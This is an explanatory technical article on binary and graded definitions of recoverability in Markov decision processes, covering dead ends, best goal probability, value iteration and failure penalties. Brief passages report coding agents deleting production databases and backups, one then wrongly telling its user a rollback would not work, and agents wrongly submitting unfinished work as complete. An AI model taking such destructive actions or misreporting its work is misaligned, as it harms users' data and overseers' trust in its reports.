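# Binary and graded definitions of recoverability in sequential decision-making

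## What does it mean for an agent's situation to be recoverable?

In sequential decision-making, recoverability is the extent to which an agent can still reach its goal from its current situation. An agent here is anything that chooses actions one after another, such as a robot's planning program or a language model that types commands into a computer. Early actions limit later ones. If an agent repairing a database deletes the only copy of the data it needs, it can no longer complete the repair. A less serious mistake, such as settling on a wrong explanation of the fault, leaves success possible but less likely.

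Researchers have defined recoverability in two main ways. Binary definitions divide situations into those from which the agent can still succeed and those from which it cannot. Graded definitions measure how likely the agent still is to succeed, or how much it has lost.

### States, actions and chance

Both kinds of definition use terms from the Markov decision process, a mathematical model of repeated choice under uncertainty. The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* separates the agent, which learns and decides, from the environment, which is everything outside it. At each step the process is in some state s, the agent takes an action a, and the process moves to a new state s′ with a probability that depends only on s and a. A state includes everything about the situation that bears on the future, so knowing how the process reached that state doesn't help predict what may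 happen next.

For example, an agent might have to repair a shop's order database after a crash has damaged one table. It has a backup from the night before and can issue a limited number of commands. The state consists of the contents of the database and the backup, the number of commands left, and any notes the agent has made. The actions are commands to read a log, query a table, restore a table from the backup, or delete a file. The same command can have different results by chance. A restore may finish, or the connection may drop halfway and leave a half-written table.

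A policy is the rule an agent uses to pick its next action, and it can be random. Language models usually follow random policies because they sample their output, so two runs from the same starting point can diverge at the first command. Each run ends in a terminal state, which determines the outcome. In the example, the run succeeds if the agent hands over a database that contains every order and passes an integrity check. It fails if the agent hands over anything else or runs out of commands.

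The value of a policy from a state is the total reward that an agent following the policy can expect from there on. *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (2025) gives the usual formula, the average over runs of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ shrinks later rewards when it is below 1. If the reward is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, and γ is 1, then every successful run totals 1 and every failed run totals 0, so the average is the probability of success. V(s), the probability that a particular agent succeeds if it continues from state s, is therefore a value in this sense.

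A second number, the best goal probability P*(s), does not depend on which agent is acting. *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (Kolobov, Mausam and Weld, 2012) defines it as the highest probability of ever reaching the goal from s that any policy can achieve. For a given policy, this probability is the sum of the probabilities of first reaching the goal at step 1, at step 2 and so on. V(s) can never exceed P*(s) because the agent's own policy is among the candidates.

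Language-model agents add a complication because they seldom see the whole state. The repair agent sees the output of the commands it has run, but not the parts of the disk it has not read. *Agent Lightning* (2025) therefore models such an agent's task as a partially observable process, in which the model's input is only the visible or necessary part of the state and one action is all the text it generates in a single call. In agent runs, then, the history of actions and observations so far stands in for the state. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (Shen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) defines V(h) as the probability that the agent succeeds if it continues from history h with its remaining step budget.

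### Two families of definition

The yes-or-no definitions originated in planning and need only P*(s). A dead end is a state from which no policy can reach the goal, so P*(s) = 0. Kolobov and colleagues were interested in dead ends because the standard planning model they set out to extend assumes that some policy reaches the goal with certainty from every state, and its basic algorithms fail to converge when that is false.

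A rescue state, at the opposite extreme from a dead end, is one from which some policy reaches a good outcome with probability one. The term comes from *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (Fatemi, Killian and colleagues, 2021), which studied patients with sepsis in intensive care. The process can continue from either kind of state. A patient in a rescue state still needs the right treatment at every later step, and an agent in a dead end may keep issuing commands for a long time before the run ends.

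Graded definitions instead give a number, which may be the remaining chance of success, as with P*(s) and V(s). Alongside their two labels, Fatemi and colleagues use a quantity of this kind, the "maximum hope of a positive outcome" for each treatment in each state. The number may also be a loss. In *Recoverability Has a Law*, Vuddanti and Chittiprolu (2026) study language models that call external tools. They define Expected Recovery Regret as the extra loss from an agent's way of recovering compared with the best possible way, where loss counts unresolved tool failures and the cost of the text the model processes. They concede that this regret cannot be computed directly because the best policy is unknown, so in their experiments they compare against the best policy they tested.

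### Whose future play counts

Definitions of recoverability differ in how finely they grade it and in whose behaviour they assume from now on, the best possible policy's or this agent's. People easily confuse these two choices because the classic yes-or-no definition assumes the best possible policy, while much of the graded measurement on language models concerns the agent under test. But every combination occurs. The maximum hope of Fatemi and colleagues is graded and assumes the best possible policy. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, apply a yes-or-no label to coding agents. They use "unrecoverable" to mean only that they did not observe the agent recovering, and they say explicitly that they do not know that recovery was impossible.

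The best evidence that the second choice matters in practice comes from *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026). The researchers collected 129 errors that language-model agents had made in their own attempts at customer-service and other tool-using tasks, saved the exact state after each error, and had 12 models continue from there. Before running the models, they tried to determine whether each error could be fixed. For 57 errors, they executed a sequence of permitted actions that repaired the damage. For 15, they showed from the environment's code that no available operation could repair it, and for the remaining 57 they could not tell. Of the 57 errors with a working fix, 12 were never corrected by any model, even when the researchers supplied repair guidance.

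That result does not show that any one model's chance was zero, because each model in the main study had only one run per error and level of help. Correcting an error also achieves less than completing the task. Dokme and colleagues add that a fix can exist even when the agent lacks the information to find it. This caveat applies to P*(s) in general, because the maximum runs over all policies, including one that happens to type the right account number without any way of knowing it. Best goal probability is in that sense a generous standard, and anyone who uses it to judge an agent should say what information the imagined best player has.

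### Four states of a database repair

The table sets out four states that the repair agent might reach. The probabilities are stipulations, chosen to keep the two choices apart.

| State | Best goal probability, P*(s) | Agent's success probability, V(s) | Dead end? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.95 | 0.70 | No |
| Wrong diagnosis adopted | 0.90 | 0.20 | No |
| Backup mostly corrupted | 0.02 | 0.01 | No |
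| Backup deleted | 0 | 0 | Yes |

In the clean state, the agent has done no harm. This is not a rescue state, because even the best policy fails one time in twenty, when a restore goes wrong through no fault of the agent. The agent's own chance of success from the clean state is 0.70, averaged over what it might do next. If it adopts the wrong diagnosis in one run out of five, and succeeds in 20% of those runs and 82.5% of the others, its overall chance is 0.2 × 0.20 + 0.8 × 0.825 = 0.70.

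In the second state, the agent has blamed a faulty index for damage caused by an interrupted write, and has used some of its commands on the index. The data and the backup are intact. A better policy would drop the theory and restore the table, though its chance of success would be slightly lower than before because fewer commands remain. This agent tends to keep working on the index, so it has lost most of its own chance of recovery. This state is realistic, since Shen and colleagues read four failed coding runs closely and found that the decisive step was usually adopting a wrong diagnosis.

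In the third state, a clean-up script has overwritten most of the backup. A salvage tool has a 2% chance of reading the damaged blocks correctly, and the agent thinks of using it about half the time. In the fourth state, the backup is gone and no other copy exists.

The strict yes-or-no definition counts the first three states as recoverable, since P*(s) is above zero in all of them. It therefore groups a routine repair with a near-dead end, a state whose best probability of reaching the goal is positive but very small. Using V(s) instead of P*(s) gives the same result, because the agent's chance of reaching the goal is also above zero in these states. Separating the third state from the first requires a graded measure or a cut-off above zero.

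The second row shows the effect of the other choice. Under the best policy, a wrong diagnosis does little damage, and the large drop in the chance of recovery comes between the second state and the third. But under the agent's own policy, most of that chance is already gone by the second state. The gap between the two columns is widest after the wrong diagnosis, at 0.70, where a better agent would make the most difference, and it is zero once the backup is gone. An evaluator who looked only at this kind of regret, state by state, would therefore find no fault with the agent's actions in the one state where the data can't be recovered.

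Two real incidents show how hard it can be to tell which row an agent is in. In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database belonging to the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, then told him that a rollback would not work (Fortune, 2025). Lemkin recovered the data by hand, so the state was not a dead end. Nobody re-ran the agent from that point, so its own chance of recovering the data is unknown. But an agent that acts on a false belief that recovery is impossible is in much the same position as the one in the second row.

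In the other incident, recoverability depended on which actions count. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records that an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wiped the data of PocketOS, a rental-management platform, and caused a 30-hour outage. The cloud provider, Railway, first said that it could not recover the database or its backups, according to Tom's Hardware, which later reported that Railway had restored the data, apparently in full. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, written for Railway, explains that the agent's call deleted the storage volume at once, "with no way to undo it", but that Railway also kept offsite backups against disasters. The loss was therefore final through the interface that the agent had used, but not for Railway's engineers. In the model, those engineers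 are part of the environment, so if the agent's possible actions include asking them for help, P*(s) was above zero all along. A claim that a state is dead thus depends on a list of permitted actions, which people often leave unstated.

The choice of definition affects both how evaluators judge long runs of language-model agents and which remedies they consider. Zhao and colleagues annotated 1,184 failed runs on command-line tasks. Half had made their decisive error by step 7, and by around step 12 half had passed the point after which the annotators saw no correct recovery. If success was impossible after that point, only prevention, such as tighter permissions or protected backups, could have helped. If many of these runs resembled the wrong diagnosis in the table, a second opinion or a fresh start might have been enough. Rates of self-recovery are ambiguous in the same way. *When to Intervene?*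 (2026) found that agents recovered from 71.9% of their errors on average in successful runs and from 37.8% in unsuccessful ones. The lower figure could reflect harder errors, worse decisions after the error, or both. To tell these apart, an evaluator needs evidence about what was still possible from the state the agent had reached, as well as a record of what the agent did next.

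## When is a state dead in the strict sense?

A run has entered a dead end once nothing can save it. The term has two formal definitions, which agree when every run must end in success or failure but differ when an agent can stall forever.

### Goal out of reach, or failure certain

Kolobov and colleagues define a dead end as a state s from which no policy can reach the goal, so P*(s) = 0. The definition doesn't depend on how the run ends or whether it ends at all.

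The other definition is based on failure. *Dead-ends and Secure Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi, Sharma and colleagues, 2019) defines a dead end as a state from which an agent reaches an undesired terminal state after some number of steps, whatever actions it chooses. Fatemi and colleagues' 2021 paper on sepsis expresses this as a probability. If Pr(failure | s, π) is the probability that an agent following policy π from state s ends in failure, then s is a dead end when Pr(failure | s, π) = 1 for every policy π.

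One example is a grid called Life-Gate, where an agent looks for a "life gate" and must avoid "death gates". In one region, whichever of its five actions the agent picks, it moves one cell towards a death gate with probability 0.7 and stays in place with probability 0.3. Crossing a cell takes about 1.4 steps on average. The agent could stay in one cell for any number of steps, but the chance that it never reaches the death gate is zero. Since it observes only its own position, it can't see that its choices no longer affect what happens.

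The opposite extreme is a rescue state, where P*(s) = 1. Fatemi and colleagues prove that a state is a rescue state exactly when at least one action leads, with probability one, to another rescue state or to immediate success.

States with 0 < P*(s) < 1 have neither label. In the database repair, these include the clean state, the wrong diagnosis and the mostly corrupted backup. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (2023) divides all states into failure states, dead ends and safe states. It defines "safe" as everything outside the first two groups, so a state from which the best policy fails 98 times in 100 counts as safe.

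### An agent that can stall

Suppose the repair agent has deleted the only backup and, unlike in the earlier example, has no limit on commands. It has two actions left. Checking the status returns it to the same state. Handing over the database ends the run in failure because orders are missing.

No policy can reach the goal, so P*(s) = 0 and the state is dead under Kolobov and colleagues' definition. But a policy that checks the status forever never fails, so not every policy is certain to fail, and the state is not dead under Fatemi and colleagues' definition.

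If the agent hands over the database with probability q at each step, the probability that it has failed by step n is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. For q = 0.01, this is 63% after 100 steps and above 99.99% after 1,000. Unless q = 0, the agent eventually fails with probability one.

Fatemi and colleagues assume that from every state, some trajectory with positive probability reaches a terminal state. This doesn't exclude the stalling agent, since handing over the database is such a trajectory. Their proofs treat every run as ending in death or recovery, which requires the stronger assumption that no policy can go on for ever. That assumption is reasonable for a stay in intensive care. Without it, the status check would have a "maximum hope of a positive outcome" of 1 even though no positive outcome exists, because this quantity equals one minus the smallest probability of a negative outcome.

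The disagreement disappears when every policy must end in success or failure. The failure probability of each policy is then one minus its success probability, so the smallest failure probability is 1 − P*(s), which equals one exactly when P*(s) = 0. A step limit guarantees that every policy ends in success or failure, provided that the state records the number of steps left and that running out of steps counts as failure.

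When there is no limit, the better definition depends on what counts as failure. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery*, failure is a safety violation. A robot that stands still forever commits none, so it is sensible to call its state safe. Recoverability, however, concerns reaching the goal, and a robot that can only stand still cannot reach it, so P*(s) = 0 is the better test.

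### Finding dead ends without knowing the probabilities

Whether P*(s) is zero depends only on which transitions are possible. If some path of possible transitions leads from s to the goal, a policy that takes the actions along it succeeds with probability at least the product of the transition probabilities on the path, which is above zero. If there is no such path, no policy can succeed. *The Complexity of Graph-Based Reductions for Reachability in Markov Decision Processes* (Le Roux and Pérez, 2017) states that, for a fixed set of transitions, P*(s) is zero exactly when no such path exists, whatever positive probabilities are assigned to the transitions.

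In a known, finite model, a backward search therefore finds every dead end. Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues give the procedure in a 2011 tutorial on the automated checking of probabilistic systems:

1. Start with the set of goal states.
2. Add every state that has at least one action with a positive probability of landing in the set.
3. Repeat until no more states join. The states left outside are the dead ends.

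In the repair example, the first round adds the states in which a complete database is ready to hand over. The next round adds the clean state, because a restore may finish, and the state with the mostly corrupted backup, because the salvage tool may work. No round adds the state with the deleted backup.

The backward search is exact, unlike many numerical methods. In the tutorial's four-state example, an agent moves from the start to a choice between two actions. The safe action succeeds with probability 0.3, fails with probability 0.1 and otherwise returns the agent to the start. The risky action succeeds or fails with equal probability. The backward search needs two rounds to reach every state except the failure state. Value iteration, a standard method that keeps updating its estimates until they barely change, stops after 23 rounds with an estimate of 0.748 for the start, where the true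 value is 0.75. The error is harmless in this example, but a method that stops once its estimates change by less than 0.001 can stop while a state with a very small chance of success still has an estimate of zero.

Similar searches find the other labels. To find the states from which failure is certain, one first collects the states from which some policy can avoid failure for ever. The stalling agent's state is one of these. One then rules out the collected states and, repeatedly, any state with an action that might lead to a state already ruled out. Failure is certain from the states that remain. The search for rescue states must check that some action keeps all its outcomes among the candidates and also offers a chance of progress towards the goal. Without the check for progress, a state where the agent could only circle harmlessly for ever would qualify.

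The method also works for one particular agent, because fixing the agent's policy turns the model into a Markov chain, which has transition probabilities but no choices. *A Comparison of Sequential and GPU Implementations of Iterative Methods* (2012) describes the search for that case. The probability of reaching the goal is zero for states that can't reach it, one for states that can't reach any of the zero-probability states, and between zero and one for the rest.

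*Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability* (Otsubo, 2024) calls a state a dead end for a policy when that policy has no chance of reaching the goal from it. This label may add little for language models. If sampling gives every permitted command some probability, the agent has some chance wherever a path exists, so V(s) = 0 only where P*(s) = 0. An agent that almost never types the right command then has the same strict dead ends as an expert. Otsubo also defines an "attention state" as one from which at least one policy has no chance of reaching the goal. Nearly every state in the repair example qualifies, since the agent can always hand over an empty database.

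The main obstacle in practice is that the model may be too large to search or may not be available. The search takes polynomial time in the number of states, but a situation described by 100 yes-or-no facts can have 2¹⁰⁰ states. Kolobov and colleagues note that planners aren't given the set of dead ends in advance and have to infer it while planning. Tasks done by language models seldom come with a list of transitions to search. Dokme and colleagues had the code of their environments and could still classify only 72 of their 129 errors.

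### Why a dead end is permanent

Every possible successor of a dead end is either another dead end or an outright failure. Suppose instead that some action in a dead end s led with probability p > 0 to a state s′ from which the goal is reachable. An agent could take that action and then follow the best policy from s′, succeeding with probability at least p × P*(s′) > 0, which contradicts P*(s) = 0. Fatemi and colleagues prove the corresponding result under their definition. A state is dead exactly when every action leads, with probability one, to another dead end or to immediate failure.

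Because dead states are permanent, the label is useful for locating failures. A run that enters a dead end has one first dead state, and no later step can change that. Permanence also helps with learning. Fatemi and colleagues point out that the values of dead ends don't depend on the values of other states, so under certain assumptions an algorithm can learn which treatments to avoid without learning which are best. They describe this as an exponentially smaller problem.

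All this assumes a fixed set of actions and transitions, which is why the PocketOS data could be permanently unrecoverable for the agent but still recoverable by Railway's engineers.

### The smallest change can flip the label

The labels don't depend on the size of probabilities, so they leave out most of what an evaluator would want to know. *The Complexity of Reachability in Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (2020) studies models in which some transition probabilities are unknown. It proves that if a policy's chance of reaching the target is exactly zero or exactly one, changing the transition probabilities does not affect that chance, as long as the same transitions stay possible. The corrupted backup would make the state dead if the salvage tool's chance of working fell from 2% to exactly zero, but not if it fell to one in a billion or rose to 98%.

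If the agent with the deleted backup has a disk-recovery tool that works with probability ε on each independent try, and a failed try does no harm, then the best goal probability with n tries left is 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. When ε is one in a million and n is 100, this is about 0.0001, so the state is a near-dead end. If the agent can keep trying forever, P*(s) is 1 and the state is a rescue state, although success takes a million tries on average. If ε is 0, the state is a dead end. Without a step limit, an arbitrarily small change to one transition can therefore turn a dead end into a rescue state, or the reverse.

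Under the strict definition, whoever writes the model has a lot of influence over how states are classified. If the model gives every command a one-in-a-billion chance of destroying the machine for good, no unfinished repair is in a rescue state. If it always allows a tiny chance that someone finds a forgotten copy, no unfinished repair is in a dead end either. Neither assumption is absurd, and data from real runs could hardly test them.

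Doubt about which transitions are possible also makes it harder to compute whether the goal might be unreachable. This problem is NP-complete when the number of unknowns is not fixed, so no efficient general method is known. It is hard because ruling out one transition may make another possible, since the probabilities of an action's outcomes must sum to 1 and several actions may depend on the same unknown. Checking whether the goal might be reachable takes only the usual search, with every doubtful transition counted as possible.

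### Feasible and catastrophic actions

*Off-Policy Evaluation via Off-Policy Classification* (Irpan, Rao and colleagues, 2019) gives a third binary definition, as part of a method for ranking learned robot controllers using only recorded data. The tasks last at most T steps and end in success or failure. An action in a given state is feasible if an optimal policy still has some chance of success after it, and catastrophic otherwise. A state is catastrophic if all its actions are. In this setting, a state is catastrophic exactly when P*(s) = 0, and the step limit rules out endless stalling.

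Unlike the others, Irpan and colleagues' definition labels actions first and has no counterpart to the rescue state. "Feasible" covers everything from certain success to one chance in a billion. The definition is meant to help score a whole policy, whereas Fatemi and colleagues want to warn against particular treatments. Irpan and colleagues prove that a policy succeeds over T steps with probability at least 1 − T(ε + c). Here ε is the policy's average chance per step of making its first catastrophic choice, and c is the largest chance, over all feasible actions, that bad luck leads to a catastrophic state. With T = 20, ε = 0.01 and c = 0.005, the guarantee is 70%. With T = 100 it is −50%, which is uninformative. Fatemi and colleagues also criticize the bound as uninformative for long tasks in dangerous environments.

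Treating all chances above zero alike can make c large. Using the salvage tool on the corrupted backup is feasible, but if a failed attempt destroys what is left, c is at least 0.98. The guarantee is then worthless for any task of two or more steps, even for a policy that never damages the backup, because c is a maximum over the whole model.

Recorded runs also provide only positive labels. Every action in a successful run must have been feasible, but a failed run may contain no catastrophic action, because the agent may have been unlucky or played badly later. Irpan and colleagues therefore treat the actions in failed runs as unlabelled. They score a learned value function by the share of actions from successful runs that it rates above a cut-off, minus the share of all recorded actions rated above the same cut-off. This score predicted the relative performance of policies better than the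 baselines on several tasks, including the transfer of an image-based robotic grasping policy from simulation to the real world. It can rank policies without establishing whether any particular failed run contained a catastrophic action, or which action it was.

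## What changes when recoverability is graded by chance of success or by cost?

Unlike the strict labels, the best goal probability P*(s) distinguishes a 2% chance of success from a 98% chance, but computing it requires the actual transition probabilities.

### Computing the best goal probability

Kolobov and colleagues characterise P* by a Bellman equation, which relates the value of each state to the values of the states that may follow it. P*(s) is 1 if s is a goal state. For every other state where the agent still has a choice,

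P*(s) = maxₐ Σ T(s, a, s′) P*(s′),

where T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a moves the process from s to s′, and the sum runs over all next states s′. A terminal state that counts as failure has the value 0. With the mostly corrupted backup, the salvage tool leads to success with probability 0.02 and to a dead end otherwise, so P*(s) = 0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0 = 0.02.

Value iteration uses this equation as an update rule. It starts with a guess for every state, replaces each guess with the right-hand side computed from the current guesses, and repeats. P* always satisfies the equation, but other functions may too, and the method can converge to one of those.

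Suppose the agent with the corrupted backup has no command limit and can also check the status, which leaves the state unchanged. If x is the value of that state, the equation becomes x = max(x, 0.02), and every number from 0.02 to 1 solves it. Value iteration that starts from 0 moves to 0.02 and stays there. If it starts from 1, it stays at 1, which would mean that success is certain. Searching for dead ends beforehand doesn't help, because this state is not a dead end.

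Such traps arise wherever an agent can circulate forever within a set of states, called an end component. Azeem, Kretinsky and Weininger (2025) explain in *Sound Value Iteration for Simple Stochastic Games* that P* is the smallest solution of the equation, so iteration from zero converges to it, while iteration from one converges to the largest solution. With the backup deleted, the equation is x = max(x, 0). Its smallest solution is P*(s) = 0, and its largest is 1, which is also the "maximum hope" that Fatemi and colleagues' formula gives a stalling agent. The two definitions of a dead end thus correspond to two solutions of the same equation.

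Starting from zero avoids the trap, but planners that search only part of a large model need to start with optimistic estimates so that they can safely ignore states that already look bad. Starting from zero also doesn't show how far the estimates still have to rise. In *Sound Value Iteration*, Quatmann and Katoen (2018) ran two standard verification programs, PRISM and Storm, on a small model where the true answer was 0.75. Both stopped once their estimates were changing by less than one in a million, and returned 0.7248.

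One remedy is to run value iteration from below and from above, and stop when the two results are close. This took about 300,000 rounds on the same model. It also requires removing the traps first. Azeem and colleagues describe doing this by merging each end component into a single state that keeps only the actions leading out. In the example, this removes the status check and leaves x = 0.02. Kolobov and colleagues instead let the updates settle, then examine the graph of the actions that currently look best. If the solution is false, their procedure changes the estimates and resumes the updates.

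Quatmann and Katoen's method reduces the number of rounds by using the share of runs still undecided. Consider a process that succeeds with probability 0.01 at each step, fails with probability 0.01 and otherwise continues. Half of the runs that end are successes, so the probability of eventual success is 0.01 / (1 − 0.98) = 0.5. Azeem and colleagues report that iteration from both sides needs 682 rounds to come within a millionth of this value, and that Quatmann and Katoen's method needs one.

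### The agent's own chance

The agent's success probability V(s) satisfies a similar equation that averages over the actions the agent might take instead of using the maximum. The clean state's value of 0.70 came from such an average.

In the database repair, P* and V rank the four states in the same order, but the sizes of the losses differ greatly. An evaluator using P* would attribute 93% of the total loss to the corruption of the backup, while one using V would attribute 71% to the wrong diagnosis.

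Coding agents show a gap of this kind when they take over unfinished work. *SWE-Residual* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested five frontier models on the same tasks from a clean start and from the state left by another agent that had wrongly submitted its work as complete. The models received the original request but no hint that the earlier attempt had failed. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of programming tasks, their success rates were 20.6 to 53.5 percentage points lower when they started from the other agent's work than from a clean start.

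Most of this loss must have been in V, because the earlier agent's changes were uncommitted edits to a code repository. A few version-control commands would have restored the original files, and the best policy could then have proceeded as from a clean start. The models usually didn't do this. In 58.9% to 88.2% of their failed runs, depending on the model, they submitted with exactly the same tests failing as at the start, although they passed most of those tests when they started clean. On a second benchmark, Terminal-Bench, success fell by 20.6 to 34.9 points. The inherited state there could include installed software and running programs, so some of that loss may have been in P* as well.

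The models' ranking by V on DeepSWE also changed between the clean start and the inherited state, so no single scale of difficulty fits all agents. Shen and colleagues deliberately accept this dependence on the agent because they want to decide when to restart a particular agent, and that decision depends more on its own prospects than on an ideal agent's.

### Putting a price on failure

The probability of success doesn't measure the cost of reaching the goal. A repair that takes ten commands and one that takes ten thousand can have the same P*(s). The usual planning model that includes cost is the stochastic shortest path problem, in which each action has a cost and the agent minimises the expected total until it reaches the goal. Under Kolobov and colleagues' assumptions, a run that never reaches the goal has infinite cost. If every policy has some chance of entering a dead end, every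 policy has infinite expected cost, so expected cost can't be used to rank them.

Kolobov and colleagues offer two approaches, which differ in whether failure has a finite penalty. A person who misses a concert loses at most the value of the ticket, so a cheap flight with a risky connection can be a better choice than hiring a jet. For climbers on Everest, no finite penalty is adequate for a fatal accident.

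The infinite-penalty model, iSSPUDE, is meant for the second kind of case. It ranks policies by their probability of reaching the goal and breaks ties by expected cost over the runs that succeed. A planner can solve it in two stages, first computing P* and discarding every action that doesn't achieve the maximum, then minimising cost using transition probabilities adjusted to describe successful runs only. The adjusted probability of moving from s to s′ is T(s, a, s′) P*(s′) / P*(s). If an action leads with equal probability to states where P* is 0.9 and 0.3, then P*(s) is 0.6 and the adjusted probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25, meaning that three quarters of the successful runs pass through the better state.

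iSSPUDE gives strict priority to the probability of success, so it can select a much longer plan for a tiny gain in that probability. For example, it selects a plan that succeeds with probability 0.950001 and takes ten thousand commands over one that succeeds with probability 0.95 and takes ten.

The finite-penalty model, fSSPUDE, charges a fixed amount D for failure and minimises the total. The obvious version, in which the agent pays D on entering a dead end, has an odd consequence. Suppose a state has one action, which costs ε(D + 1), reaches the goal with probability ε and otherwise leads to a dead end. The expected cost of that state is

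ε(D + 1) + (1 − ε)D = D + ε.

A dead end costs only D, so the state from which success is possible counts as worse than the one from which it is impossible. Kolobov and colleagues add that raising D can't resolve the paradox, which is true of their example because the action's cost rises with D. If the action has a fixed cost c, the state costs c + (1 − ε)D, which is less than D as soon as D exceeds c/ε. A large enough penalty therefore corrects the ranking of any given state with a fixed action cost, although for every penalty one can construct another state that counts as worse than a dead end.

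Their repair is to let the agent give up anywhere. The cost of a state becomes

J(s) = min{ D, minₐ [C(s, a) + Σ T(s, a, s′) J(s′)] },

where C(s, a) is the cost of action a. No state can now cost more than D. The change is equivalent to adding an action that costs D and ends the task as though the agent had reached the goal, which turns the problem back into an ordinary shortest path problem. Standard algorithms then apply, and the planner doesn't need a list of dead ends in advance.

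In the repair example, suppose each command costs 1 and the best available plan uses an average of 10 commands from the clean state, 14 after the wrong diagnosis and 5 with the corrupted backup. If every failure ends in a dead end, the costs are as follows.

| State | P*(s) | Cost when D = 100 | Cost when D = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.95 | 15 | 35 |
| Wrong diagnosis adopted | 0.90 | 24 | 64 |
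| Backup mostly corrupted | 0.02 | 100 | 495 |
| Backup deleted | 0 | 100 | 500 |

With a penalty of 100, trying to salvage the corrupted backup would cost 5 + 0.98 × 100 = 103, so the agent does better to give up, and the state has the same cost as a dead end. With a penalty of 500, the agent does better to try. In general, a single attempt that costs c and succeeds with probability p is worth making only if p is greater than c/D, where D is the penalty. This threshold is 5% for the smaller penalty and 1% for the larger. The finite-penalty model therefore contains a cut-off that depends on the penalty, even though it looks fully graded.

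The cut-off can also exclude states from which success is certain (P*(s) = 1). If a repair is sure to work but takes 120 commands, an agent with D = 100 abandons it. J(s) thus measures whether recovery is worth its cost.

### How large a penalty is enough?

A finite penalty for dead ends influences the probability of success only indirectly. Kolobov and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has a start state, a goal and a dead end. One action costs 1 and leads to the goal or the dead end with equal probability. The other costs 3 and always reaches the goal. When the penalty D is 4, the risky action has an expected cost of 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3, the same as the safe one. Minimizing expected cost alone then doesn't favor the policy that always succeeds over the one that fails half the time. A lower penalty favors the risky action, and a higher one favors the safe action.

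| Penalty D | Cost of giving up at once | Cost of the gamble | Cost of the sure route | Chance of success under the cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 3 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 0.5 or 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 6 | 3 | 1 |

When the penalty is above 4, the sure route always has the lowest cost. Kolobov and colleagues state a general theorem that every such problem has a finite threshold, and that with any penalty above it the finite and infinite models have the same optimal policies. With a penalty at or below the threshold, an optimal policy for the finite model may have an arbitrarily low chance of success.

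The threshold depends on how much a safer policy raises the average cost and the chance of success. If the safer policy has an average cost of c₂ before any penalty and succeeds with probability p₂, and a riskier one has an average cost of c₁ and succeeds with probability p₁, the safer policy has the lower total cost on average once the penalty D exceeds (c₂ − c₁)/(p₂ − p₁). In the three-state model, this threshold is 2/0.5 = 4. If ten extra commands raised the chance of success by one in a million, D would have to exceed ten million. Calculating the threshold therefore requires the success probabilities that the penalty was supposed to make unnecessary. Kolobov and colleagues know of no principled way to choose D, though they say a suitable value is usually easy to guess from the problem.

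With a guessed penalty of D = 500, the finite model gave a policy that was optimal under both criteria on each of 21 problems from two planning-competition domains, Exploding Blocks World and Drive. Solving it was at least ten times faster than solving the infinite model. The difference was greatest on problems where the agent could avoid dead ends altogether. On those problems, the infinite-penalty solver's optimistic initial estimate of P* = 1 was already correct, but the solver still had to rule out traps by building a graph that could include every reachable state and every action.

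The speed also depended on good software for recognising dead ends. Without it, a solver may have to raise the cost of a looping dead end one unit at a time until it reaches D. When Kolobov and colleagues increased D to 500 million, the running time changed by a factor of at most 1.5, but it rose by orders of magnitude when they switched off the heuristics that recognise most dead ends. The experiment is good evidence that a rough guess can be enough on problems like these, but it doesn't show how to tell whether a guess is above the threshold on a new problem.

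The equivalence theorem is also too strong, because the infinite-penalty model compares costs over successful runs only, while the finite-penalty model averages over all runs. Suppose two repair plans each succeed half the time, and no plan does better. Plan A starts with a one-command step that ruins the backup in half of all runs, and otherwise finishes with a nine-command restore that always works. Plan B is a single nine-command restore that works half the time and otherwise ruins the backup. A successful run costs 10 under plan A and 9 under plan B, so B is better under the infinite-penalty model. Averaged over all runs, plan A costs 5.5 + 0.5D and plan B costs 9 + 0.5D, so A is better under the finite-penalty model however large the penalty D is. A large penalty does guarantee the highest probability of success, which is the part that Kolobov and colleagues' proof sketch addresses,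 but it doesn't guarantee the same choice among policies that tie on that probability.

Later papers differ on whether to count the cost of failed runs. In *Stochastic Safest and Shortest Path Problems*, Teichteil-Königsbuch considers the policies most likely to succeed and minimises the cost of their successful runs only, so this method would choose plan B. In *Efficient Solutions for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems with Dead Ends*, Trevizan et al. start from the same policies but include the cost of reaching a dead end, which favours plan A. If failed runs use up the same money or computing time as successful ones, their cost should be included in the total.

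But including it can reward a policy for failing early. In *Minimizing Conditional Cost with Goal-Reachability Guarantee in Stochastic Shortest Paths with Dead-Ends*, Roche, Watanabe and Chanel compare a safe route that always succeeds at a cost of 20 with a risky one that succeeds 40% of the time at a cost of 25. The risky route is worse on both counts, but its failures cost only 5 before any penalty. With a penalty of 10, its average cost is 0.4 × 25 + 0.6 × (5 + 10) = 19, which is lower than the safe route's 20. This example assumes the agent incurs the penalty only in a dead end. Under Kolobov and colleagues' cap, the agent would give up at the start for a cost of 10, so it would no longer prefer the risky route but would also never try the safe one.

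Otsubo objects that it is unclear how the penalty relates to the resulting probability of failure, and proposes limiting that probability directly. Roche and colleagues likewise let the user choose a minimum probability of success, then minimise the cost of successful runs. In their test problem, a vehicle crosses a road network, and a flat tyre without a spare is a dead end. When they combined a minimum with a penalty for failure, the penalty often determined the success rate. With a penalty of 50, the policy succeeded about 94% of the time even when the required minimum was 15%, and with a penalty of 100 it always succeeded. Their own method kept the success rate close to the requested probability.

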